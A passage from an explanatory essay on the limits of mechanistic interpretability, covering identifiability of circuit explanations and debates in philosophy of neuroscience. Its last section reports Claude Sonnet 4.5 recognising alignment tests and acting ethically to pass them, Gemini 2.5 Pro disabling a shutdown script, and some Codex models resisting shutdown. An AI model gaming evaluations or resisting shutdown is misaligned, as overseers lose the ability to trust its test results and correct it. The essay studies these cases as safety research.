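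One of Sutter and colleagues' own results supports this reply. Their translation had low accuracy on test sentences with names that were not in its training data, apparently because it had learned facts about particular names. Testing new cases is therefore a good way to expose an overcomplicated translation, though it doesn't work for a task like XOR, which has only four inputs and so leaves no new cases to test.

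### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A random network is useful for checking a method because researchers know that it has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects cases in which standard methods still produced explanations for random networks. Maps of the pixels that supposedly drove an image classifier's decision can still look plausible after researchers randomise its weights, and sparse autoencoders find seemingly meaningful features in random transformers.

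The paper separates four problems that people often lump together as fragility. The first is estimation error, where results vary with the sample of data or the random seed. The second is misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. The third is non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The fourth is a mismatch between measurement and claim, as when researchers decode a concept from a network and report that the network computes it.

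Non-identifiability has two sources. In underspecification, there is too little evidence to choose between explanations, as when someone sees only the inputs and outputs of XOR. In overdetermination, the network actually contains several pathways, each able to produce the behaviour alone, as in the earlier example of an output that is the larger of two signals. The paper recommends narrowing the range of permitted explanations for underspecification and using more revealing interventions for overdetermination.

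It also proposes treating an explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler stand-in that answers chosen causal questions about the network. Researchers should state which questions they care about, what kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure a wrong answer. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average of D(network's answer, e's answer)

where D measures the difference between two answers and the average covers all the chosen questions. The task is identifiable if exactly one permitted explanation has the lowest error.

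Suppose researchers ask only what the toy XOR network outputs for each input. Both methods then have an error of 0, so the task is not identifiable. If the researchers instead ask about swaps of a single value in the same network, the first method still has an error of 0, but the second, with P as "a and not b", has an error of 6/16.

To catch explanations that would fit a random network equally well, the paper proposes a statistical test. Researchers apply their whole method to B randomised copies of the network and count how many of them, k, score at least as well as the real one. They then calculate

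p = (1 + k) / (1 + B)

If 3 of 100 random copies match the real network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. A small p means that random weights would rarely do as well.

The paper applies this test to probes of BERT's activations. At every layer, probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing, but their results were statistically indistinguishable from those on the random copies. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, did better on BERT than on the copies only in the middle layers. BERT's other layers may still carry the information, since even random layers keep traces of the input words and the test measures only what training has added.

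The choice of random copy matters too. One test of whether a small Pythia model represents where places are compared the model with a copy that had randomised layers but kept the original representations of words. Those representations alone explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. The last layers of the trained model explained more than the randomised ones, which is better evidence that the layers themselves had learned some geography.

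These tests are cheap and worth running as a matter of routine. They cannot choose between two explanations that both beat the random copies.

### Simplicity, better experiments and the true algorithm

Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, turn this preference into a formal rule. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of its description and choose the least complex explanation that meets a minimum standard of faithfulness. The explanation must describe each part well enough for someone to reconstruct what the part does, so getting the final output right is not enough.

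Which method of computing XOR is simpler depends on which operations count as one step. If "and", "or" and "not" each count as one step, the first method has four steps and the second has five. But if "but not" is also a single step, the methods become "(a or b) but not (a and b)" and "(a but not b) or (b but not a)", with three steps each. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that complexity depends on the person interpreting the network. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra component is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation, and they found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their networks.

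Choosing the simplest explanation can even lead to a wrong one. Suppose a network has two signals that both copy its input, and it outputs the larger. A circuit with either signal alone reproduces the network's behaviour. These two circuits are equally simple, and both are simpler than the full mechanism, but each leaves out half of it.

Additional interventions single out one explanation in this case. If we force the first signal to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but a circuit that contains only the second signal predicts 0. Forcing the second signal rules out the circuit that contains only the first, so only the circuit with both signals predicts every output correctly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that adding questions can never increase the number of explanations that answer every question correctly. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance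 which interventions will separate the candidates.

Realists hold that a network implements one particular algorithm, whether or not anyone can find it. The paper doesn't reject this view but argues that realists need evidence that singles the algorithm out, which is what identifiability means. The toy network gives realists some support. After we add R, it still computes XOR by the first method, which anyone can confirm from the weights because R has a weight of zero in the output. The swap test became uninformative only because the translation could use information that the network doesn't use. We can check artificial networks this way, but mostly not brains, and tracing what millions of weights do with each piece of information is much harder.

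Realists also have to allow that a network might use both methods at once and combine the results. The correct account of its algorithm would then include both.

### When do two explanations really conflict?

Many explanations of the same network are compatible. The toy network detects whether its inputs differ, computes "(a or b) and not (a and b)", and outputs 1 when P − Q is at least 1. These statements describe one process in different amounts of detail. The two XOR methods conflict only if each is meant to be a complete explanation of the same hidden units. Méloux and colleagues were looking for conflicts of this kind, so they kept the behaviour and the type of simplification fixed.

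Two circuits can also look like competing explanations when they are not. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and must continue with "D". They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, and those for rare words were larger, which made it look as though the models had a special mechanism for rare words.

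But circuits found with one group of words worked about equally well on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with the same group of words produced different circuits. Each search was apparently picking one of many interchangeable versions.

To make sure that their tests could detect a real difference, the team trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. In six models where ablations had already shown that copying and answering from memory relied on different components, the tests detected two mechanisms.

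They also found that a common way of scoring circuits makes it harder to see that different circuits do the same job. The method keeps every outgoing connection from the chosen components, including those outside the circuit, which raised some circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Other circuits are not interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines how reasonable choices of analysis change the claims researchers draw from circuits, and reports that its circuits differ in function as well as structure. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of particular groups of neurons in pretrained language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. So researchers have to check in each case whether two circuits are interchangeable, by testing each one on the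 inputs used to find the other.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, Méloux and colleagues' relabelled formulas are one interpretation. The two XOR methods are different interpretations, provided the translations are restricted, because the toy network with P and Q implements only the first method.

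Sun and Toneva also developed a score that estimates whether two models share an interpretation, without needing to know what that interpretation is. They make altered versions of each model by changing parts that don't matter for the task. They then check whether each model's internal activity is more similar to that of its own altered versions than to that of the other model. If they can't detect a difference in similarity, the score is close to 1.

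They tried this on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 versions of each. Pairs of versions of the same algorithm scored high. Pairs of different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while pairs of a sorting and a counting algorithm scored 0.01. The method therefore seems to detect degrees of similarity as well as exact matches.

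On sentences like the one about Mary and John, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two. The low score between families agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in each. The high score within Pythia suggests that researchers could explain how a small Pythia model does this task and apply the explanation to one many times larger.

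The method still has the problems with circuits and translations. To make the altered versions, researchers must already know which parts lie outside the circuit, and a different choice of circuit could change the score. The method also compares activity only after linear transformations, so it could miss a similarity that two networks store in a more complicated form.

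## How much detail is needed, and how do partial explanations fit together?

Descriptions of the same network can all be true and differ only in how much detail they include, so experiments can't always settle which one to use. Philosophers of neuroscience disagree about whether the most detailed account explains the most, and about how accounts that leave out different things fit together.

### A minimum standard for models

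Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, proposed as a minimum standard that a mathematical model explains a phenomenon only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. The model's variables must stand for the mechanism's parts, activities or organisational features, and the mathematical relations between the variables must match causal relations in the mechanism. Philosophers call this the model-to-mechanism mapping (3M) requirement.

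Noorman and colleagues' equations for the fly's compass explain how it works because their terms stand for neurons' preferred headings and the connections between neurons. A much simpler equation, which adds the fly's turns to its starting direction, would predict the heading signal about as well. But nothing in that equation corresponds to a neuron, so it describes what the compass does without explaining how. In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver (2023) call this kind of description a phenomenal model and compare it to saying that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue", which only means that it puts people to sleep.

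Critics such as James Woodward objected that mechanists would have to reject good explanations, including ones that use the ideal gas law. Siegel and Craver reply that it depends on what needs explaining. If Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer and it pops, the gas law helps explain the pop because it describes how heating a gas makes it expand, but it can't explain the expansion itself. The 3M requirement applies only to questions about how a system's parts give it some capacity, not to questions about what caused a particular event.

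Siegel and Craver also deny that the requirement forces a model to include every detail of a mechanism. It has to include some.

### One computation, several mechanisms

Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, argued that even this modest requirement causes trouble in computational neuroscience. The main example is normalisation, in which a circuit divides each neuron's response by the combined input to a group of neurons. A simple version, without the exponents that researchers usually add, is

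R₁ = γD₁ / (σ + D₁ + D₂ + … + D_N)

R₁ is the first neuron's response, and each D is the input that drives one neuron in the group. The constant γ is the largest response a neuron can give, and σ keeps responses low when all the inputs are weak.

If γ is 100 and σ is 10, two neurons with inputs of 30 and 10 respond at 100 × 30/50 = 60 and 100 × 10/50 = 20. If the stimulus becomes ten times as strong, the inputs rise to 300 and 100, but the responses rise only to about 73 and 24. The first neuron still responds three times as strongly as the second, so the pair still signals what kind of stimulus it is, and neither neuron reaches its limit. If a second stimulus is added to the original weaker one and drives a third neuron at 50, the denominator doubles from 50 to 100, so the first neuron's response halves to 30, although its own input hasn't changed.

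Researchers have found this pattern in the fly's sense of smell, in the retina and in the visual cortex of mammals, but the biology behind it varies. In the fly, inhibitory neurons do much of the dividing. In the visual cortex, inhibition may matter less than other effects, such as synapses that weaken with heavy use.

Chirimuuta wants to explain why such different circuits all normalise. A neuron has a limited range of firing rates, and normalisation lets it use that range efficiently for both weak and strong stimuli. The explanation holds whichever cells and molecules do the dividing. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, makes a similar argument about another mathematical model, of behaviour shared by neurons that differ in their molecular details.

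Normalisation is good evidence that an explanation can ignore biological detail, but it isn't a clear counterexample to the 3M requirement. Efficiency helps to explain why evolution or learning would produce normalising circuits, and the requirement doesn't apply to explanations of how a system came to exist. If we ask how the fly's circuit normalises, the formula only describes the behaviour we want to explain. Someone who wanted to restore the first neuron's response from 30 to 60 couldn't tell from the formula which cells to silence, and in a circuit that relied on weakened synapses, there might be no such cells.

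### Leaving details out

Arnon Levy and William Bechtel argued in 2013 that mechanists should welcome abstraction, because it can reveal how a mechanism's organisation produces its behaviour. They discussed patterns of connection that recur in biological networks. In one pattern, gene X switches on gene Y, and gene Z needs both X and Y. Suppose Y takes five minutes to build up. Z stays off if X is on for only three minutes, but if X is on for 20 minutes, Z comes on after five and goes off when X does. The circuit therefore filters out brief signals. This explanation includes parts, activities and organisation, but it doesn't depend on what the genes are or what their proteins look like.

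Leaving out those details also makes the explanation more general. The claim that any circuit connected this way does not respond to brief signals covers far more cases than the same claim about one species of bacterium.

Kaplan and Craver argued in 2020 that only relevant details improve an explanation, replying to critics who took them to believe that adding detail always does. Which details are relevant depends on the contrast we want to explain, meaning why one thing happened rather than another. To explain why the normalising neuron responded at 30 rather than 60, we need to mention the third neuron's input. If the circuit uses inhibition, we probably don't need to mention the type of receptor. But if we want to know why the response fell within 5 milliseconds rather than 50, the type of receptor may be very important, because some types act much faster than others.

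That reply removes most of the disagreement with Levy and Bechtel. The remaining disagreement is about details that are relevant but make little difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* reports that Craver accepts that an "ideally complete" explanation would often be unwieldy, and that scientists leave things out for good practical reasons. On that view, a shorter explanation is easier to use but explains less than the complete one would.

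Lee and Ross doubt that completeness is a sensible ideal. Craver's earlier work required a good explanation to account for all the features of a phenomenon. Lee and Ross consider the final product of a chain of chemical reactions in a cell. We might ask why the cell makes it at a certain rate, why it boils at a certain temperature, or why it has a certain density. These questions have different answers, and there seems to be no benefit in combining them. Lee and Ross recommend explaining a precise target, such as why a fruit fly's eyes are red rather than white.

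Craver and Kaplan's use of contrasts brings them much closer to this view than Craver was in his earlier work. Both sides now judge details by whether they help answer a stated question, so without such a question nobody can say how much detail an explanation of "the brain" should have.

### Which parts, and at what level?

Judging details by their relevance works only if we can tell which parts are relevant. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that mechanists have no general way to do this. To make the argument, Franklin-Hall compares four accounts of why a neuron releases neurotransmitter from its axon after its dendrites receive some.

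The textbook account of a neuron describes channels opening, sodium flowing in, a voltage change travelling along the cell, and calcium entering at the far end to trigger neurotransmitter release. Another account goes from neurotransmitter binding to the membrane, to the slight vibration this causes, to calcium entering, although the vibration has no effect on anything later. A third divides the neuron into four chunks along its length, each of which changes the state of the next. The last describes the movement of every atom.

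All four accounts accurately describe organised parts that change over time. Only the textbook account seems to be a good explanation, and Franklin-Hall asks mechanists for the rule that excludes the others.

The vibration is the easiest to exclude. If we could stop it without affecting the binding, calcium would still enter, so on Woodward's account the vibration isn't a cause. Franklin-Hall considers this a reasonable answer but points out that mechanists borrowed the theory of causation behind it. Machamer and some others prefer to say that causes are activities, and deny that anything general distinguishes activities from other events. They therefore can't use that definition to explain what is wrong with the vibration account.

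Quarter-neurons are harder to rule out. Craver proposed several marks of a real part: scientists can detect it with different kinds of device, they can manipulate it to change other things, it exists outside contrived laboratory conditions, and it has a stable set of properties. A quarter of a neuron has all of these. It also passes Craver's mutual manipulability test, because stimulating any quarter can make the neuron release neurotransmitter, and stimulating the whole neuron changes every quarter. Franklin-Hall thinks that if mechanists accepted whichever parts scientists use, they would reduce philosophy to reporting what scientists do.

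Simon's near-decomposability, which requires stronger interactions within parts than between them, might be a better test. It would rule out the two quarters as separate parts, since current crosses the boundary between them as easily as it flows within one. A channel protein would still count as a part because it is bound together much more tightly than it is bound to the surrounding membrane. But the test would also reject Pessoa's two closely linked brain areas, which neuroscientists may have good reasons to distinguish.

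Dividing a nerve by length is also sometimes right. To find damage to a nerve in the arm, doctors stimulate it at several points, measure how fast the signal travels along each stretch, and look for the damage in any stretch where it is slow. To explain how a local anaesthetic blocks the same nerve, they would need to mention sodium channels. So a rule that always excluded lengths of nerve would be wrong, and it seems unlikely that any rule could identify the good parts without referring to the question being asked.

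Franklin-Hall raises a similar problem about levels. Mechanists often recommend explaining a phenomenon by the parts one level down, but we can't count levels until we know which parts are genuine. And if describing a neuron's parts is better than treating the neuron as a black box, it is unclear why describing the parts of those parts, and so on down to atoms, wouldn't be better still.

Lee and Ross argue that scientists should stop at the level whose causes best allow them to control, predict and generalise about the phenomenon. For example, the measles virus explains measles across a population, because vaccinating against the virus controls the disease, and nobody knows of a lower-level cause that would control it better.

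A defender of atomic explanations could reply that someone able to track and move every atom would have even more control. Lee and Ross say they are interested in science in practice, not in principle, and their rule seems right for practising scientists. But it doesn't show that the atomic account would be a worse explanation for someone with unlimited abilities. Siegel and Craver list both the relevance of parts and the choice of level among the questions philosophers still have to answer. Franklin-Hall's objection therefore still applies to mechanism as a general theory of explanation. It is a much weaker objection to particular explanations, which scientists can compare once they agree on a question.

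### Memory from behaviour to molecules

Memory is a good test of how explanations fit together, because researchers study it at many levels. In a common experiment, a mouse swims in a pool of cloudy water until it finds a platform hidden just below the surface. After some practice, it swims almost straight to it.

Part of the explanation involves the hippocampus, a brain region that contains "place cells". Each place cell is most active when the animal is in a certain spot, so the cells together act as a kind of map. Synapses in the hippocampus can also stay stronger for a long time after a burst of activity, an effect called long-term potentiation. This effect often depends on the NMDA receptor, a molecule that opens only if neurotransmitter binds to it while the receiving neuron is already active. Calcium then flows into the neuron and triggers the strengthening.

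In 1996 researchers described mice that lacked NMDA receptors in one part of the hippocampus. Synapses there did not strengthen in the usual way, the place cells were less precise, and the mice had trouble learning where the platform was. The researchers could therefore connect one molecule to changes in synapses, in the brain's map of space and in behaviour.

*Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* (Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson, 2026) describes three kinds of theory about the engram, the physical trace of a memory in the brain.

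According to synaptic models, the brain stores a memory in the strengths of the connections between neurons, and the main evidence for this is long-term potentiation. According to molecular models, the memory is inside neurons, perhaps in RNA or in chemical marks that affect which genes are active. Researchers have apparently used RNA to transfer a simple memory from one sea slug to another, and there is evidence that flatworms can keep a memory after losing their heads and growing new ones. But nobody knows how a neuron would read such a memory, and there is little evidence from complex memories in mammals.

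A third group of theories, which Mace and colleagues call supracellular, places a memory in a group of neurons, possibly in the pattern of connections among them. When researchers artificially reactivate the neurons that were active while an animal learned something, the animal behaves as if it remembers. This is impressive evidence that those neurons matter, but reactivating a neuron also affects its synapses and the molecules inside it, so the experiment can't show whether the group, the synapses or the molecules hold the memory.

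Researchers chemically erased the synaptic strengthening that had occurred when rodents learned to fear something, and could still bring the memory back. This result is particularly hard to reconcile with synaptic models, and Mace and colleagues cite it in favour of molecular ones. It also fits the idea that the memory lies in the pattern of connections, since a synapse can lose its extra strength and still connect the same two neurons. The flatworm results are harder to explain by the pattern of connections.

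### Fields that add constraints

In 2007 Craver described neuroscience as having a "mosaic unity". Its fields work together by adding constraints to an explanation of the same mechanism, as tiles add to a mosaic, and they don't have to derive their theories from one another. In *Mechanism, Explanatory Pluralism and Efficient Coding Explanation in Neuroscience*, Barberis (2017) explains that a constraint is any information that rules out some possible mechanisms or makes some more probable than others.

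Suppose a neuroscientist is 60% confident that a memory depends on synaptic strength, 20% confident that it depends on molecules inside neurons, and 20% confident that it depends on the pattern of connections. They think the memory would have a 10% chance of surviving the erasure of synaptic strength if the synaptic theory were true, and an 80% chance if either of the others were. They run the experiment, and the memory survives. Multiplying each starting confidence by the matching chance of survival gives 0.06 for the synaptic theory and 0.16 for each of the others, so their confidence should now be about 16%, 42% and 42%. The result makes the synaptic theory much less likely but doesn't help them choose between the other two. To do that, they need a different constraint, perhaps from another field.

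For Craver, two theories that give different locations for a particular memory cannot both be complete and correct, and researchers in the different fields should keep adding constraints until one theory fails. A simplifying assumption can also make two descriptions incompatible, but it is acceptable as long as it doesn't distort the phenomenon that the model is meant to explain. Shiu and colleagues, for example, gave each neuron in their simulated fly a single voltage, whereas Machamer and colleagues described a voltage change that spreads along an axon. These descriptions are incompatible if taken literally, but nobody believes that a neuron really has the same voltage everywhere.

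Critics of mechanism often say that this picture leaves too little room for different kinds of model. Barberis thinks that some of them disagree with Craver less than they suppose. Daniel Weiskopf and Chirimuuta, for example, defended many perspectives on the brain but wanted each model to identify real causes, and Craver can accept any number of such models. Barberis suggests that efficient coding is an exception, because researchers can use it to help explain a circuit without intending to describe its causes. That is debatable, because if evolution tends to favour efficient circuits, learning that a proposed circuit would be wasteful makes the circuit less probable, and so counts as a constraint under Craver's broad definition.

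### One explanation spread over many models

Craver allows a single model to count as an explanation even if it is incomplete. Hochstein (2015), in *One mechanism, many models*, argues that no model explains a mechanism by itself. Scientists always combine a model with background knowledge and other models, so the explanation is spread across the whole set, and some of the models may contradict one another.

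This convincingly describes how people use Shiu and colleagues' simulation. The simulation can help explain why activity in sugar-sensing neurons makes a fly extend its proboscis, but only to someone who knows from other models what a spike is and how it travels. Hochstein would say that both descriptions of a neuron's voltage contribute something essential, and that we don't first have to replace them with one consistent model.

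Scientists who use contradictory models need to know which assumptions to ignore, however. Anyone who believed everything in both models would believe that a neuron has one voltage and also that it has several. Scientists usually have enough background knowledge to avoid this, but they don't for the synaptic and molecular theories of memory while they still disagree about which one is wrong. Both theories might end up in a final explanation, but only if each turns out to be true of something.

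### Integration without unification

Explanatory pluralism is the view that understanding a system can require several models that do not reduce to one. Williams and colleagues draw on it when they argue against looking for a single decomposition of a network. Sandra Mitchell's version, integrative pluralism, comes from biology. Whether a bee leaves its colony to forage may depend on its genes, its age and what the other bees are doing. A model of one factor usually leaves out the rest. Mitchell argues that such models are compatible, because each describes what would happen if only one factor were at work. A biologist combines them to explain a particular colony, in which all the factors operate at once. That combination may not work for the next colony, so the models never have to merge into one general theory.

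On this view, two models often make incompatible assumptions because they isolate different causes. Some neuroscientists have tried to reconcile synaptic and molecular accounts of memory in this way, by giving synapses and molecules different roles. Mace and colleagues describe a proposal by Gold and Glanzman in which synapses hold memories temporarily and the cell nucleus stores some of them for the long term. In another proposal, by Samuel Gershman, molecules inside neurons store facts, and synapses store what the brain needs to draw inferences from those facts.

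David Colaço and Jonathan Najenson object that two models can't be integrated if they compete to explain the same phenomenon. Mace and colleagues doubt this because the models describe different levels of organisation. But both proposals they describe succeed by using synapses and molecules to explain different things, such as short-term and long-term storage. This supports Colaço and Najenson's point, and suggests that "memory storage" was too broad a phenomenon.

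Mace and colleagues don't endorse either proposal. They recommend treating the models as competitors for now, because competition leads to good experiments, and integrating the results later. To make integration easier, they want to define an engram by what it does, as a recurring causal pattern that links something an animal learned to its later behaviour. Different structures could play this role in different species, or at different times in the life of one memory. A folded napkin keeps a trace of the fold, but under this definition a trace alone isn't an engram.

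The definition helps researchers who study different structures see that they are working on the same problem, but it explains very little by itself. If an engram is whatever connects learning to recall, saying that an animal remembers because it has an engram is close to saying that a pill causes sleep because it has a dormitive virtue. Researchers still have to find out which structures connect learning to recall in each case, and Mace and colleagues agree that this requires molecular and cellular experiments.

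They also question whether the parts of a brain form a neat hierarchy. One neuron can belong to two circuits, neither of which is part of the other, just as one drummer can play in both a rock band and a jazz quartet. If such overlaps are common, nobody could arrange the brain's circuits in a single nested list, although a complete map could still show every circuit each neuron belongs to.

### Accounts that may never combine

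Helen Longino doubts that partial explanations can always be combined. In a 2013 study of research on aggression and sexuality, she argued that different approaches divide up the possible causes differently. One approach measures causes that another holds constant or leaves out, so their results don't add up to a fuller account.

Suppose people's scores on a memory test vary because of their genes and their schooling, and each contributes 4 units of variance. Genes then account for 4/8, or 50%, of the variation. If everyone later receives the same schooling, only the genetic variation remains, and genes account for 4/4, or 100%. Yet each person's brain may store memories in exactly the same way in both cases. The percentages explain differences between people in a particular population, so they can't be added to a diagram of the hippocampus as if they described one of its parts.

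The two approaches are still not completely isolated, because a gene that affects test scores might lead researchers to a molecule in the hippocampus. Longino's argument gives good reason not to expect every pair of approaches to combine, but researchers can only find out which ones do by trying. When two models make incompatible assumptions, she would ask whether they measure the same things before asking which is right. If the models measure different things, it may be reasonable to keep both indefinitely.

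Nancy Cartwright bases her pluralism on what the world is like. She argued in 1999 that we have evidence for scientific laws mainly in special arrangements, such as a well-shielded experiment, and that we shouldn't assume those laws hold everywhere. One of her examples is a banknote blowing around a city square. Physicists have no model that predicts where it will land, and she sees no reason to insist that one must exist. On this view, nature may be a patchwork, with different laws in different places and no single set that applies everywhere.

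Researchers often study long-term potentiation by stimulating slices of brain in a dish. Someone who agreed with Cartwright would want separate evidence that synapses behave the same way when a mouse swims. That is good advice whether or not nature is a patchwork. The claim that nature is a patchwork is much harder to support, since we may lack a model for the banknote simply because wind is complicated. If two models worked well in different conditions, Cartwright could accept both without expecting a deeper theory to reconcile them, whereas Craver would want to know what in the mechanism makes the difference.

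Angela Potochnik's pluralism depends more on the limits of human minds than on what the world is like. In 2017 she argued that scientists use false assumptions everywhere and have no general plan to remove them. These idealisations help people see one causal pattern among many. Treating a neuron as a single point makes it easier to see how wiring affects feeding, while a model of the channels makes it easier to see how a spike travels. Potochnik would not expect a better model to replace both, because a model that included everything would hide the patterns.

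Her argument is compatible with one complete truth about the brain. It also fits what happened with the worm and the fly, where a detailed map became useful only after researchers asked a narrow question. The argument implies that an explanation's value depends on who needs it. A person or an AI system that could keep track of much more at once might need fewer idealisations than we do.

### Does anything go?

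Critics often complain that pluralism would excuse any explanation, since people could defend a bad one as a different perspective. Weiskopf and Chirimuuta tried to prevent this by requiring explanations to describe real causes. Barberis thinks this requirement concedes too much to mechanists, because it excludes models that help explain something without describing its causes.

Lee and Ross, who are pluralists about types of causal system, offer a more general test, which is that a distinction or a model has to serve a scientific purpose such as prediction or control. For example, they argue that biologists are right to distinguish cascades from mechanisms. If one unit of an enzyme produces ten units of a second, and each of those produces ten units of a third, one unit of the first leads to 100 of the third. That amplification explains how blood can clot so quickly after an injury. A mechanist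 could reply that enzymes are parts with activities and an organisation, so a cascade is just one kind of mechanism. But both sides would reject an account of clotting that got the enzymes wrong.

Pluralists can accept several good answers to different questions and still reject bad answers to the same question. Watson's theory that RNA has holes of different shapes was a perspective on protein synthesis, but it was false. The membrane's vibration doesn't explain the release of neurotransmitter, because stopping the vibration wouldn't affect the release.

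The complaint is fairer when two models answer the same question and someone calls them complementary to avoid choosing between them. Anyone who calls synaptic and molecular theories of memory complementary should be able to say what each one explains and what evidence would count against combining them. Gold and Glanzman's proposal can meet that standard. If the nucleus stores old memories, then disrupting the relevant changes in the nucleus long after learning should destroy a memory even when the synapses are intact, and erasing only the synaptic changes should leave the memory recoverable. If experiments showed the opposite, the proposal would be wrong.

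## What can piecewise understanding guarantee about an AI system?

Neuroscientists can compare explanations of memory that leave out most of the brain. But a company about to release an AI model often needs a complete answer, because it wants to know whether the model will ever deceive its users or help someone build a weapon.

Local evidence can support the claim that a particular mechanism contributed to a particular behaviour. For example, researchers at Anthropic showed, without having to examine the rest of the model, that a step representing Texas helps Claude 3.5 Haiku get from Dallas to the state capital, Austin. But the claim that no mechanism for harmful behaviour exists covers every part of the system and every input it might receive, so a single exception would make it false.

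### A part that almost never switches on

Suppose a model registers 20 yes-or-no facts about each request, such as whether it is in French or mentions a certain year. Each fact x is 1 if true and 0 if false, and one unit in the model has the activation

a = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀ − 19)

The activation is 1 when all 20 facts are true and 0 otherwise. When it is 1, the model does something harmful. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations of true and false facts. If all are equally likely, 1,000 random tests have about a 0.1% chance of including the harmful one.

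For every other combination, ablating the unit changes nothing, and the unit plays no part in anything else the model does. Researchers could correctly explain the model's behaviour in the other 1,048,575 cases and still be wrong about whether it is safe. Examining 99% of the model's parts wouldn't establish that it is safe either, since the unit could be in the remaining 1%.

Anyone who read this unit's weights could work out what it does. In a large network, hundreds of neurons might share the job, with each one doing something harmless by itself. The danger would then lie in how the neurons connect, and even a complete list of what each one responds to could miss it.

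Ordinary testing supports a weaker claim. If a model passes n independent tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 3/n of similar inputs. After 1,000 passes, the limit is 0.3%, so a model that handles 10 million requests a day could still fail 30,000 times a day. This limit depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as in normal use.

### A model that recognised its tests

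That assumption failed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model had become much better at recognising tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass them.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with a steering vector, a direction in activation space that researchers add or subtract to change a model's behaviour. They can make one by running the model on two contrasting prompts and subtracting one set of activations from the other. If v is the resulting direction and h is the model's activations during a test, they replace h with

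h − αv

where α controls how strongly they steer. When the team subtracted a vector for awareness of tests, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved at a rate of roughly 8%.

The researchers understood very little of what was happening inside the model, but they didn't need to understand more, because one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about a whole system. Partial understanding is therefore much more useful for showing that a model is unsafe than for showing that it is safe.

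The model's true rate of misbehaviour could be higher than 8%, because the steering only partly solved the problem. It could also be lower, if the vector contained concepts related to misbehaviour and so caused some of the misbehaviour the team saw. Nanda, Engels and colleagues don't think this happened, but they call it an important possibility to check. They also consider today's alignment tests highly contrived.

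### Google DeepMind changes course

Nanda, Engels and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, used the Sonnet case to explain a change in their work. They had been aiming to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely. In December 2025 they announced that they would instead concentrate on specific safety problems, using whatever method worked.

They gave two main reasons. The first was that models had become more interesting to study. Earlier models rarely recognised that they were being tested or exploited loopholes in their tasks, so researchers had little such behaviour to examine. The second was that they were disappointed with progress in reverse-engineering, including their own. Superposition across several layers was still a problem, and self-repair made the results of ablations hard to interpret. Models had also started to use tools and hold long exchanges,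 which made the process to be explained much more complicated than a single pass through the network.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders contributed a lot to the disappointment. The team spent much of 2024 on them, and mostly measured how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct a model's activations with a given number of active features. Better designs reduced the error. Eliminating it would have been very useful, but nobody knew what a smaller error meant, and it was unclear what anyone could do with one.

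The team learned more by trying the features on practical tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. Using the features to remove knowledge from models also worked poorly. Sparse autoencoders did help researchers discover things they weren't looking for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it knows facts about. When researchers already had a question in mind, they usually did better by collecting suitable examples and studying those directly. In the Sonnet case, the simple vector from a single pair of prompts worked best.

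The team now picks a "proxy task" for each project, a measurable task on a current model that stands in for a problem expected in future models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* includes an investigation of why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused by two instructions, one to finish some maths problems and one to allow the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

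That is a convincing explanation of what Gemini did, and nobody had to examine the network's internals to find it. But it doesn't extend to other models. When another group, Palisade, tried the same clarification on some of OpenAI's Codex models, the models still occasionally resisted.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues suspect that clear structure drives the most important features of a network's behaviour, while a long tail of messy rules also affects its performance. Interpretability has succeeded mainly with the clear structure. Nanda and his colleagues are content to ignore the messy rules or limit the damage they can do, but a rare and dangerous mechanism could easily be among them. Nanda accepted this limitation in a 2025 interview, saying he saw no realistic way to reach the "robust guarantees" some people want. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, described the field's most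 ambitious vision as "probably dead" in summarising Nanda's view.

### Anthropic's new priorities

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, where the interpretability team now focuses on research that could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

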